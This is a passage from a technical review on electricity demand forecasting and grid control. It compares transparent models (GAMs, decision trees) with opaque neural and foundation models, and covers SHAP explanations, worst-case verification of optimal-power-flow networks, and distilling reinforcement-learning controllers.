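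The paper describes TFT and another Transformer, TimeXer, as the more practical choice for operators, mainly because they make good use of weather data. Weather inputs cut TimeXer's solar error from 3.85% to 3.53%, whereas TimesFM could not accept them. At solar sites left out of training, TimesFM's error was 4.73%, TFT's 6.11% and TimeXer's 6.81%, so these figures do not support the paper's claim that TFT and TimeXer forecast better at new sites.

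These results conflict with FETS less than they seem to. Za'ter and Hodge tested an earlier generation of models, and their untrained forecasts used no weather data. They limited the context to twice the forecast horizon, so a day-ahead forecast used at most two days of history. A forecast of Monday's load would have used only data from the weekend. In FETS, accuracy kept improving as the context grew to about three weeks. The Texas figures are therefore weak evidence against a current model with weather inputs and a longer history.

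The practical alternative to TimesFM in this study was TFT, a smaller model that is also opaque. TFT has about 2 million parameters and TimesFM has 200 million, but nobody can follow how either one produces a forecast. Za'ter and Hodge included neither a transparent model nor a naive forecast, so their results don't show how much accuracy a transparent model would lose or how hard the task was.

### Explaining one forecast with SHAP

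If nobody can read the model, an after-the-fact explanation may still show which inputs drove a forecast. SHAP, one such method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the forecast and the model's average output. An input's SHAP value is its average effect on the forecast over every order in which the inputs could be added.

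In an invented example, a model forecasts load on a cold public holiday from two inputs.

| Inputs supplied | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10,000 |
| Temperature only | 11,200 |
| Holiday flag only | 9,000 |
| Both | 9,800 |

Adding the temperature first raises the forecast by 1,200 MW, but adding it after the holiday flag raises it by only 800 MW, perhaps because closed offices need less heating. The SHAP value for temperature is the average of these two increases, +1,000 MW. The holiday flag lowers the forecast by 1,000 MW if added first and 1,400 MW if added second, so its SHAP value is −1,200 MW. The two SHAP values add up to −200 MW, the difference between 9,800 and 10,000 MW.

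The forecast for a cold holiday is 400 MW lower than the separate effects of the cold and the holiday would suggest, and SHAP assigns half of this difference to each input. An operator who reads "+1,000" and "−1,200" cannot tell that cold adds less to the forecast on holidays. An EBM with a temperature-and-holiday term would show this directly.

The number of model runs the calculation needs also doubles with each added input. Two inputs require 4 runs and 20 require more than a million, so most software estimates the values from a sample of runs. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other days, which requires still more runs and adds further error.

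Foundation models largely avoid the problem of missing inputs, because they accept contexts of different lengths and work with or without covariates. Hertel and colleagues used this flexibility to calculate exact SHAP values. They sorted the inputs into seven groups: four periods of past load, plus temperature, sunshine and the holiday flag. Covering every combination of these groups takes 128 forecasts, which Chronos-2 completes in about five seconds, fast enough for day-ahead forecasting, and TabPFN-TS in about six minutes.

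The explanations mostly matched what engineers know about load. In winter, colder weather than the day before raised the forecast, and more sunshine lowered it because rooftop panels reduce net load. The explanations also helped diagnose errors. On 7 January, the first working day after the Christmas period, Chronos-2 forecast too little load because, according to the SHAP values, the previous day's low load had pulled the forecast down. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) reports that, in December, a network trained on TSO load treated low load as normal and ordinary working days as exceptions. This made some sense given the long holiday season, but control room operators would want to know about it.

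### Correlated inputs

SHAP values are harder to interpret when inputs move together. Suppose a model receives readings from two weather stations that always agree, but its formula uses only station A. On a cold day it forecasts 1,000 MW more than average. How SHAP divides the 1,000 MW between the stations depends on how the software replaces station A's reading. If it substitutes readings from random days, station A gets the full 1,000 MW and station B gets zero. This matches the formula, but the software has to run the model on combinations of readings that never occur. If it substitutes only readings consistent with station B's, each station gets 500 MW, because B's reading is enough to determine A's. This avoids the impossible combinations but credits an input that the model ignores.

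The values can also change when the forecasts don't. Retraining on slightly different data might make the model use station B instead of station A. Since the stations' readings are always the same, every forecast would stay the same, but the first method would move the whole 1,000 MW from A to B.

Pesenti and O'Sullivan note that their conclusion is very different from that of an earlier SHAP study of Nord Pool, the Nordic electricity market, which found prices from three days earlier to be the most important input. The disagreement does not necessarily reflect a flaw in SHAP, because the two studies explained different models, and Pesenti and O'Sullivan's Nord Pool network did not include prices from three days earlier.

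One reply to the objection is to explain correlated inputs as a group. If the two weather stations count as a single input, that input gets 1,000 MW under either method, before and after retraining. Pesenti and O'Sullivan similarly add up the SHAP values of 24 hourly inputs, and Hertel and colleagues group past load by period. Grouping loses detail, since an operator learns that last week's load mattered but not which hours.

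Grouping does not help when the operator wants to tell the correlated inputs apart. Yesterday's load already reflects yesterday's cold, so Chronos-2 can infer some of the weather without any temperature data. On the TransnetBW data, past load accounted for 89% of the total SHAP importance and the three covariates for 11%, but removing the covariates raised the error by 37%. The 11% share therefore badly understates how much the weather feed and the holiday calendar mattered.

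Retraining can shift a GAM's effects between correlated inputs too, but its curves still show how the forecast would change with temperature. SHAP values describe one forecast and do not show what the model would predict from different inputs.

### Proving limits on a neural network

When a bad output could overload a line, an operator may care more about how bad a neural network's answers can get than about why it gave them. Formal verification proves a limit on this for every input in a given range, not only those in a test set.

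The main power system example is optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand without breaking the limits of lines and generators. A neural network trained on solved cases can imitate the solver much faster. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) gave the first worst-case guarantees for such networks, using a simplified version of the problem that assumes constant voltages. It bounded how far a network's solution could exceed a generator or line limit, how far it could be from the best solution and how much extra it could cost.

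The method relies on the network's simple structure. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable for each neuron can represent which case applies, and once all these variables have values, the network is a linear formula. An optimisation program can then search the combinations for the demand pattern that causes the worst violation, ruling out large groups of combinations at once. If the search finishes, the answer is exact.

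The networks had three layers of 50 neurons and covered grids of 9 to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. On the 118-bus grid, which has a maximum load of 4,242 MW, the worst generator violation in 100,000 sampled cases was 149 MW, but the true worst case was 998 MW. The worst line violation was 511 MW, nearly 33 times the 15.6 MW found by sampling. Across all the grids, the guaranteed worst violations averaged 6.7 times the sampled ones. These gaps are a strong reason not to rely on test data alone, including for the forecasting models that their defenders would trust on the basis of tests.

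A guarantee of this kind may prove only that a network is unsafe, but engineers can use it to find what to fix. The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range, so Venzke and colleagues trained networks on a wider range than the networks would face in operation. Excluding 8 percentage points at each end of the training range from operation cut the worst cases on three grids to below 20% of their original size. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that penalising violations of generator limits during training cut the worst generator violation by at least 25%.

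Exact searches become too slow for larger networks and for the full problem with varying voltages. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method called CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. Suppose an invented network takes two loads, A and B, each between 0.6 and 1. One neuron computes A − B, another computes B − A, each outputs zero if its result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. Each neuron alone can reach 0.4, so adding their separate limits gives 0.8. CROWN bounds the first output by 0.5 × (A − B + 0.4) and the second by 0.5 × (B − A + 0.4). When it adds these bounds, A and B cancel and the limit is 0.4, which is the true maximum. In larger networks the limits are usually above the true maximum, but they are quick to compute.

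Because CROWN is fast, Giraud and colleagues could penalise the worst-case bounds during training. They then used a slower, more precise version to verify the trained networks, which had three layers of 75 to 250 neurons and covered grids of 57 to 793 buses. In networks that predict each generator's output and voltage, the new training cut the worst violation of generator power limits by at least 55%. The worst generator voltage violation fell to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 of nominal voltage on the others. A violation of 0.1 is still large, so verification here establishes how far the network can exceed the limits but doesn't guarantee that it stays within them.

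An operator can also check each answer as it arrives. The same networks pass their predictions to a conventional power flow solver, which calculates the full state of the grid and ensures that supply matches demand. With this step, they were 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem conventionally. Networks that predict all the voltages directly, without this check, were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster but left small mismatches between supply and demand.

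The proofs hold only for the specified grid and load range, so they do not cover a record peak above 100% of nominal load or a line outage, which changes the equations. The networks were also far smaller than TimesFM, which has 200 million parameters. A GAM without pair terms needs no verification program, because its largest possible output is the sum of the highest points on its curves.

Verification also needs a requirement that engineers can write as an equation, such as a generator's limit. Tomorrow's demand cannot be written that way, so no proof can show that a load forecast will be accurate, and forecasters have to rely on testing and monitoring instead. TS-Arena, a promising live testing platform, records forecasts before the outcomes are known, so models cannot have been pretrained on the answers. Obermeier and colleagues note that it does not yet support weather covariates or systematically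 compare foundation models with methods such as XGBoost.

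## The case for training an opaque model and deploying a transparent one

As a compromise, engineers can use an opaque model to search for a good forecast or a good way to control a device, train a transparent model to copy the opaque one, and deploy only the copy. Machine learning researchers call this distillation and call the opaque model the teacher.

The copy may be the same decision tree that someone else would use to explain the opaque model after the fact, but its errors have different consequences. As an explanation, the tree is misleading wherever it disagrees with the opaque model, which was Rudin's objection. If the tree makes the decisions itself, it always describes them accurately, so disagreements with the opaque model may still cost money but no longer mislead the reader.

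Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain why a tree trained to copy a neural network might do better than one trained directly on the data. Questions near the bottom of a tree apply to only a small fraction of the examples, so the tree tends to fit their quirks. A neural network usually generalises better, and it can label as many extra examples as the tree needs. On images of handwritten digits, their tree reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true answers and 96.76% when trained partly on the network's predictions, while the network reached 99.21%. On a table of measurements of printed letters, the tree's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the network reached 95.9%. Copying closed about half of the gap between tree and network on the digits and about a sixth on the letters.

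A load forecaster has years of correct answers to learn from, which limits what an opaque teacher can add. Controllers have no such record, because a battery's history contains only what the old controller did. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a tree to the history of a battery in a campus building, and the tree earned about €1,420 less than the existing controller over the test period. A teacher that has searched for better actions gives the tree better examples to learn from.

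### Distilling a controller

The teacher is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its weights to increase a reward, such as money saved. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, the state consists of the latest imbalance price estimate, a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage, the farm's accumulated deviation from its schedule, its estimated forecast error and the minute within the 15-minute settlement period. The action is the number of megawatts by which the farm should depart from its schedule.

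Researchers then run the trained teacher in the simulator and record each state and the action the teacher took. They fit a transparent model that predicts the action from the state. A decision tree suits a short list of possible actions, and an EBM suits a continuous quantity such as power in megawatts.

Finally, the copy runs in the simulator in place of the teacher. This closed-loop test is necessary because the copy's actions determine which states it meets next. A small mistake can lead to a state that the teacher never visited, where the copy has no examples to follow and may make a larger mistake. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that reduces this problem. In each round, the copy acts, the teacher labels every state the copy reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and VIPER fits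 a new decision tree to all the data so far. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

The transparent copy may still be too large to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) shortens trees by trying small edits and re-running the policy after each one to measure the lost reward.

### Weighting each state by the money at stake

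With M recorded states, aᵢ for the teacher's action in state i and âᵢ for the copy's, the usual loss for a continuous action is the squared error:

L = (1/M) × Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

The wind farm study adds a weight ω that depends on gᵢ, the money earned or lost in the settlement period:

L = (1/M) × Σ ω(gᵢ) × (aᵢ − âᵢ)²

The weight matters when the copy is too simple to match the teacher everywhere. Suppose a wind farm can be in either of two states that a very small copy cannot tell apart, so the copy has to choose the same action in both.

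| | Ordinary period | Large surplus on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 9 | 1 |
| Teacher's action | 0 MW | −100 MW |
| Cost of each MW of error | €1 | €21 |

The unweighted loss is smallest at the average of the ten recorded actions, −10 MW. The copy is then wrong by 10 MW in nine periods and by 90 MW in the surplus, which costs €90 + €1,890 = €1,980. Weighting the loss by the cost per megawatt changes the best action to (21 × −100) / (9 + 21) = −70 MW. This costs €630 in the ordinary periods and €630 in the surplus, or €1,260 in total. The weighted copy is 36% cheaper, although its average error against the teacher is 66 MW, compared with 18 MW for the unweighted copy.

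Even the weighted loss only approximates the financial cost. Cutting output by 100 MW every time would cost just €900, but minimising the weighted loss doesn't produce that policy because squared error penalises the large deviations in ordinary periods too heavily. A copy that could distinguish the two states would match the teacher in both, and the weights would make no difference.

Payment size alone is a poor basis for the weights, because a large payment does not show that the action mattered. For example, if the farm's forecast was far too high and the price is positive, every controller loses money. The wind farm study bases the weight on the extra profit over a simple price rule. VIPER uses the difference in expected value between the teacher's action and the worst available action, so the weight is zero when all actions are equally good. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree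 of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

### Soft decision trees

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights and keeps moving in the direction that reduces the error. An ordinary tree does not allow this, since a slight shift in a threshold either changes nothing or sends an example down a different branch. A soft tree (also called a differentiable tree) sends each example down both branches with probabilities that change smoothly. At each node, the probability of going left is

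p_left(x) = σ(α × (w·x + b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight per input, b shifts the threshold and α sets how sharp the split is. Each leaf holds a probability for every possible action. Training adjusts all these numbers until the tree's action probabilities are close to the teacher's. *Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to home energy controllers.

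A soft tree is hard to read because every node mixes all the inputs. Van Puyvelde and colleagues convert it into ordinary rules by keeping only the input with the largest weight at each node. This can change the answer. Suppose a node gives indoor temperature a weight of 0.9 and hour a weight of 0.5, with b = 0 and α = 10, and both inputs are on a scale where zero is average. For an indoor temperature of −0.2 and an hour of 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.12 and the probability of going left is 77%. The hard rule uses only the temperature term, which is −0.18, so the same state goes right.

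Another way to simplify a soft tree is to keep its nodes unchanged but follow only the most probable path. Frosst and Hinton found this only marginally less accurate than averaging over all the leaves. In the wind farm study, however, it halved the share of the teacher's behaviour that a three-level soft tree explained, and the soft tree then did worse than an ordinary tree.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues also train their trees one node at a time. Their algorithm always expands the leaf that differs most from the teacher and leaves the nodes above it fixed. Branches therefore grow deep where the teacher's behaviour is complicated and stay short elsewhere.

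Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, describe the trade-off as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, measured the loss in performance on a pendulum-balancing task, where scores closer to zero are better. A soft tree scored −310 before conversion to hard rules and −1,343 after. A neural network scored −191, while the trees distilled from it scored −1,251 with five levels and −854 with eight.

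### Learning the tree directly, or correcting it

Training the tree directly, without a teacher, might avoid these losses. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train a soft tree by reinforcement learning, but it must still be converted to hard rules. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts from a single leaf and adds a split only when the expected gain in reward is large enough. Marton and colleagues' algorithm, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout. It rounds every split to yes or no when the tree acts, but treats the split as smooth when calculating how to improve it. SYMPOL scored −323 on the pendulum, close to the soft tree, and needed no conversion. It did not match the neural network on every task, scoring −57 against the network's 241 on one that involves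 landing a spacecraft.

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) compared direct learning with VIPER on 17 small tasks, using trees with at most 16 leaves. Which method did better depended largely on how good VIPER's teacher was. On one navigation task, the teacher and its copy both scored 0, while the directly learned tree scored 49.3. On a large maze with slippery floors, the teacher was good, and its copy scored 0.62 while the directly learned tree scored 0.15. None of these tasks involved a power grid, but an engineer with a simulator could reasonably try both methods and keep the better tree.

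For forecasting, another option is to keep the opaque model running as a correction:

forecast = transparent forecast + opaque correction

An XGBoost model can be stacked on an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to predict the EBM's remaining error, so the sum of the two can be more accurate than the EBM alone. But if the EBM forecasts 34,300 MW and the correction is −600 MW, an operator can trace only the first number back to its inputs. Operators could cap the correction at 300 MW, for example, which would limit both the error it can introduce and the accuracy it can add. Distillation deploys only a transparent copy of the opaque model, so it loses any accuracy the copy fails to capture, but operators can trace the whole forecast.

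### Objections and replies

How often a copy agrees with its teacher is a poor measure of how well it works as a controller. Bastani and colleagues show this with an example in which the teacher walks left along a row of positions and turns off at one spot to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except that spot and earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

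A transparent copy can lose most of the original model's gain. In Butt and colleagues' battery test, the neural network earned about €568 more than the existing controller, while the tree distilled from it earned only €29 more. Part of the loss probably came from limiting the tree to charging, discharging or doing nothing, while the network could choose any current between −60 and +60 amperes. The figures may also be quite unstable, because the test covered less than three weeks and the network's own gain fell to about €33 when the researchers retrained it without humidity data. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes the general point that a tree copy performs badly when no tree of its size can closely approximate the original model.

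Defenders reply that a copy can be tested in closed loop before it is deployed, and that it can outperform its teacher. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report that a decision tree chose the teacher's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, yet kept a simulated grid running longer than the teacher did. The teacher was only partly trained, which left room for improvement.

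In the same study, the teacher relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. The tree may therefore fail when familiar connections occur under unfamiliar electrical conditions, even if the teacher would have succeeded. Engineers also learn little from the tree about why the teacher worked. But they can at least see what the deployed tree depends on. Marton and colleagues read a tree that had solved a maze and found that it only followed the wall, without looking for the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal, and they retrained it on mazes with random layouts.

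Engineers can also sometimes repair a copy by hand. Bastani and colleagues used a program to check a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong, and found a starting position from which it lost. The original network did not lose from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. They added one node and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses under the model's assumptions.

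If 99% of the records come from calm days, a small tree can agree with its teacher 99% of the time without learning to handle emergencies. Dmitruka and Freivalds recorded only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, which reduces this problem, and VIPER's weights have a similar effect. Neither method helps with an emergency that the simulator never produces, and the teacher's own action may be wrong in a state it rarely met in training. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that a real grid would need separate limits on the tree's actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

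### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on how large the error gap is on real grid data. If a well-built EBM comes within a percent or two of the best opaque forecaster, there is little reason to train a teacher or to run an opaque model with extra checks. If a foundation model with weather inputs is 20% more accurate, Rudin's argument fails for that task, and training a transparent copy helps only if the copy recovers much of that gain.

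A gap in error also has to affect costs or reliability to matter. A typical error of 220 MW instead of 200 MW may not change which power stations a TSO runs, but it costs money for a trader who pays for every megawatt-hour of imbalance. Costs can also differ without such a gap. In the wind farm study, two EBMs matched the teacher equally well, but the one trained with value weights had imbalance costs about 8% lower.

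Yearly averages are a poor guide to how a model handles rare events, because a winter storm may fill only a few dozen of the year's 8,760 hours. Rudin's side can point out that engineers can see where a transparent model's temperature curve runs out of data. Defenders of foundation models can answer that pretraining on many series may have included similar extremes from elsewhere. The middle view, training an opaque model and deploying a transparent one, relies on simulated emergencies, so it depends on whether the simulator represents them correctly.

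The value of transparency depends on whether people can use it. Neither Butt and colleagues nor Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested their trees with human users. Transparency helps control-room staff in daily operation only if they correct a GAM's forecasts better than an opaque model's, though an auditor may want it regardless. If they do, the models should be compared on their corrected forecasts, and a GAM that is 3% less accurate on its own could be more accurate after correction.

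## Demand forecasting: how much accuracy transparent models give up

Published comparisons disagree widely. In some, a transparent model forecasts demand slightly better than an opaque one, and in others its error is more than 50% higher. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, since many researchers tested a weak transparent model against strong opaque ones or the reverse.

### The Karlsruhe benchmark

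Hertel and colleagues ran the most careful recent benchmark, though their only transparent model was linear. They compared ten models and a naive rule on three datasets. The first is the hourly load of TransnetBW, the transmission system operator for the German state of Baden-Württemberg, from 2015 to 2025, with 2024 and 2025 as the test period. The second covers 200 low-voltage feeders in the same state (the local cables that supply groups of buildings), with a test period of one year. The third covers 287 customers of a Portuguese energy company from 2011 to 2014, with only the last five months as the test period.

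At every hour of the test period, each model forecast the load for the next 96 hours from past load, the calendar and the weather. After the 100 tuning trials per model, the team trained the models once for the Portuguese dataset. For the two German datasets, it retrained them monthly on all earlier data. The naive rule repeats the load of the last day of the same type, counting Sundays and holidays as one type.

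The table gives the MAE, and below it the two measures of cost for the linear model against the Transformer.

| | TransnetBW (MW) | 200 feeders (kW) | 287 customers (% of average load) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 355.3 | 5.51 | 10.35 |
| Linear model | 237.7 | 3.99 | 9.76 |
| LightGBM | 186.0 | 3.49 | 8.86 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 186.5 | 3.22 | 7.92 |
| Transformer | 143.6 | 3.18 | 7.99 |
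| **Relative gap** | **66%** | **25%** | **22%** |
| **Share given up** | **44%** | **35%** | **75%** |

On the TransnetBW data, the linear model's extra error of 94 MW is about 1.5% of the average load. For the customers, the relative gap is the smallest of the three, but the linear model gives up 75% of the Transformer's small gain over the naive rule. The Transformer improved on that rule by only 23%, and the linear model by 6%. Measured by RMSE, the share given up falls to 36%.

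These figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a readable model would give up. On the TransnetBW data the linear model has nearly as many weights as the Transformer, 940,128 against 1,078,657, and the team did not test a GAM. LightGBM's results give a rough idea of how accurate a GAM might be, since the best GAMs often come close to boosted trees on tabular data. A GAM that matched LightGBM would have a relative gap of 30% for TransnetBW, 10% for the feeders and 11% for the customers. These gaps are much smaller than the linear model's, but 30% is still substantial for a TSO.

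### GAMs against neural networks before 2025

In older studies, GAMs and similar models usually matched or beat opaque models. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (Hirose, 2020) forecasts the Tokyo Electric Power Company's load a day ahead. Its transparent model adds the effect of recent load to the effect of the day's maximum temperature, and the temperature effect varies smoothly over the day. The model's average error was 4.6% of load, against 6.4% for a support vector machine, 6.5% for a random forest and 6.7% for LightGBM.

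Differences in inputs probably explain much of that lead. If yesterday was very hot and today is mild, Hirose's model removes the effect of the heat from yesterday's load before using it to forecast today's. The opaque models received yesterday's load and today's temperature but not yesterday's temperature, so they could not make the same correction. Hirose's result therefore shows mainly that a well-designed model beats a general-purpose one that has less information.

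Berrisch, Narajewski and Ziel (2022) made a fairer comparison in *High-Resolution Peak Demand Estimation Using Generalized Additive Models and Deep Neural Networks*. They won a competition run by Western Power Distribution, a British network company that wanted to know whether it could stop collecting expensive minute-by-minute readings. The task was to estimate the highest and lowest one-minute load at a substation within each half hour, given the half-hourly average. The GAM and the neural network received the same 21 inputs. Before each of the 12 test months, they tuned the network over 1,000 trials and then averaged 50 trained networks.

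The full GAM had an RMSE of 0.1150 MW, compared with 0.1174 MW for the network and 0.2670 MW for a naive estimate. An equal-weight average of the network, the full GAM and a smaller GAM reached 0.1137 MW. This average counts as opaque because it includes the network, so using the transparent full GAM instead raises the error by about 1% on this task. The task differs from forecasting because the models were given the average load of the half hour in question and of the ones before and after it, which left much less to learn than a next-day forecast does.

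For longer horizons, the main comparison is Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, which forecasts hourly load up to a year ahead in 24 European countries, from 100 starting dates. Summed over the countries, the MAE was 16.77 GW for the GAM, 17.58 GW for a neural network and 20.52 GW for repeating the load from a year earlier. The network beat the GAM in eight countries, including France and Italy. It was very small, with eight inputs and, by the formula in the paper, five neurons in a single hidden layer, so a modern network might overcome the GAM's 5% advantage.

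Zimmermann and Ziel also tested three linear regression models common in load forecasting, and the best of them had a summed error of 37.9 GW, more than twice the GAM's. Part of that gap arose because the regressions had no holiday terms, but it is still a good reason to think that the Karlsruhe figures overstate how much accuracy transparent models give up.

### New comparisons on French regions and British feeders

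Two papers from autumn 2026, *GraphToolbox* and *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, report much larger gaps between GAMs and opaque models. Both compare graph neural networks, which can use data from neighbouring places to forecast for one place, with GAMs as reference models. They give the same GAM results for French load, which the TSO publishes for 12 regions. The RMSE was 1,228 MW for a single national GAM and 1,200 MW for separate regional GAMs.

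In the *Diagnostic Protocol* paper, gradient-boosted trees trained on all the regions together had an error of 859 MW, lower than any of the eight graph networks. The better GAM's error was 40% higher, at 1.67% of load against 1.16% for the trees. This is strong evidence that GAMs do not always match boosted trees, particularly as the test year was 2019, before the pandemic. *GraphToolbox* adds two neural networks to the comparison, an LSTM with an error of 1,078 MW and the foundation model Chronos-2 with 1,647 MW. The GAMs were much more accurate than Chronos-2.

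The ranking was different on 500 British feeders. A GAM of the combined load had an RMSE of 223.5 kWh, and separate GAMs for each feeder had an RMSE of 329.4 kWh. The best graph network's RMSE was 140.6 kWh, so the better GAM's error was 59% higher. t0-gamma, a pretrained network not trained on the feeders, reached 144.6 kWh, and Chronos-2 reached 170.2 kWh.

The graph networks had only nine days of training data on the feeders, and the GAMs presumably had no more. Nine days in one season show almost nothing about how load responds to heat or frost, so a GAM has hardly any curve to fit, while a pretrained network can use patterns learned from thousands of other series. *Graph Neural Networks for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2025) leaves out GAMs, partly because its British data included only the calendar and past consumption as inputs. That is a weak reason, since a GAM can use past consumption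 too, but it is consistent with the GAMs' poor results on the feeders.

A GAM can also learn from many series at once, as Triebe and colleagues' model for MISO does, which would help where each series is short. In both 2026 papers, the GAMs were reference models, and the research effort went into the graph networks. A GAM's error depends heavily on which terms it includes, so a better formula could reduce the 40%.

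### What a simpler GAM loses

The full GAM that Berrisch and colleagues used has a curve for each of the 21 inputs and a surface for each of the 210 pairs of inputs. It is transparent by definition, but 210 surfaces are too many to study in practice. They also tried a reduced GAM with only the 57 pairs that involve the current load, its curvature or the sunshine. Its RMSE was 0.1155 MW, 0.4% higher than the full GAM's, and the computing time fell from about three hours to two minutes.

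A GAM with just three curves and no pairs, which an engineer could take in at a glance, had an RMSE of 0.1423 MW. That is 24% higher than the full GAM and 21% higher than the neural network. A GAM of unlimited size gives up almost no accuracy on this task. Berrisch and colleagues did not test a medium-sized model with all 21 curves and perhaps five heatmaps, which is probably the size an operator would want.

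Other restrictions can make a model easier to interpret without reducing its accuracy. Hirose fitted the Tokyo model with and without requiring nonnegative coefficients, and the error was 4.6% both times. Without the restriction, the estimated effect of weather was often large and negative during working hours, offset by an exaggerated effect of past load. This breakdown of demand would have misled anyone who used it to plan energy savings.

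A transparent model loses accuracy when its formula leaves out an important term. When Zimmermann and Ziel removed the holiday terms from their GAM, the error rose by 16% in Germany but only 1% in France. Removing temperature raised it by 18% in France, where many homes have electric heating, and by 5% in Germany. These increases are as large as many of the reported gaps between transparent and opaque models, so a researcher who picks a poor formula could easily blame transparency for the result.

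GAMs train fast enough to be tuned thoroughly. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) reports that training one additive model of French load took two seconds and searching 160,000 combinations of settings took 257 seconds.

### Aggregation and horizon

The relative gap in the Karlsruhe benchmark was much larger for the TSO than for the feeders. One reason is that random behaviour averages out over millions of people but not over a few dozen homes. Suppose that unpredictable behaviour causes a typical error of 0.5% of load for a whole region and 20% for one feeder. Suppose also that the opaque model adds an error of 1% of its own and the transparent model 2%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

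total error = √(random² + model²)

For the region, the total errors are 1.1% and 2.1%, so the transparent model's is 84% higher. For the feeder, they are 20.02% and 20.10%, a difference of 0.4%. The transparent model is equally inferior in both cases, but noise hides the difference on the feeder. Semenova and colleagues describe the same effect when they argue that noisy problems allow simple models.

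Real feeders are less extreme than the example, but the Transformer still clearly beat the linear model on them, so they must contain patterns that the linear model misses. The benchmark's datasets also aren't neatly ordered from large loads to small ones. The Portuguese customers aren't households, because the Transformer's average error on them, 40.6 kW, is more than twice the average load of a German feeder, about 16.5 kW. They were also easier to forecast than the feeders relative to their load, with a Transformer error of 8% against 19%. The British feeders, which had little training data, had a larger gap than France as a whole. The amount of history for each series seems to matter at least as much as its size.

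The best opaque model to compare against depends on the forecast horizon. On the TransnetBW data, LightGBM was the most accurate for the next hour, Chronos-2 for two to six hours ahead, and the Transformer for longer horizons. A study that tested a GAM only on the next hour could therefore report a small gap that would not hold for the next day's schedule. A year ahead, nobody knows the weather beyond the seasonal average, so a model mostly has to capture the calendar and the general level of demand. GAMs handle the calendar well, which may partly explain the accuracy of Zimmermann and Ziel's GAM.

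### Holidays

Chronos-2 forecast several holidays badly in the Karlsruhe benchmark, which helps explain why its error on the TransnetBW data was 30% above the Transformer's. Its forecast for Good Friday 2024 was too high. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the previous holiday, 6 January, which fell on a weekend and so hardly changed the load. It forecast Ascension Day that year correctly but missed the long weekend that followed. Its forecast for Christmas Eve was also too high, because the day is not an official holiday in Germany and the holiday flag was off. Adding flags for long weekends and school holidays reduced its error only from 186.5 to 180 MW.

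An engineer can build known holiday effects into a GAM. Zimmermann and Ziel use one curve for holidays that always fall on the same weekday, such as Good Friday, and another for those with a fixed date, such as 1 May. They multiply the fixed-date curve by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the weekday, because a holiday on a Sunday changes demand little. Both curves extend into the neighbouring days, and a third covers the period from 18 December to 6 January. Modelling holidays this way addresses the mistake that Chronos-2 probably made over Good Friday.

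A Transformer with years of local data can learn holiday patterns without hand-written terms, at least for holidays that recur often enough. The GAM's advantage is therefore greatest against pretrained models and where the history is short. Someone has to write the GAM's holiday terms for each country, which is manageable for one TSO but harder for a company that forecasts in 24 countries.

### Sudden change and adaptive GAMs

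Both kinds of model fail when people change their behaviour and the model isn't updated. From October 2022 to the end of February 2023, French electricity demand was 10.6% lower than expected for the temperature and season, as households and firms saved energy after gas and electricity prices rose. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, tested day-ahead forecasts on this period. Several of the team work for EDF, the main French electricity company, whose researchers have used GAMs for years.

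An ordinary GAM keeps the curves it learned from old data. An adaptive GAM multiplies each curve by a number that changes over time:

forecast = θ₁ × f₁(x₁) + θ₂ × f₂(x₂) + …

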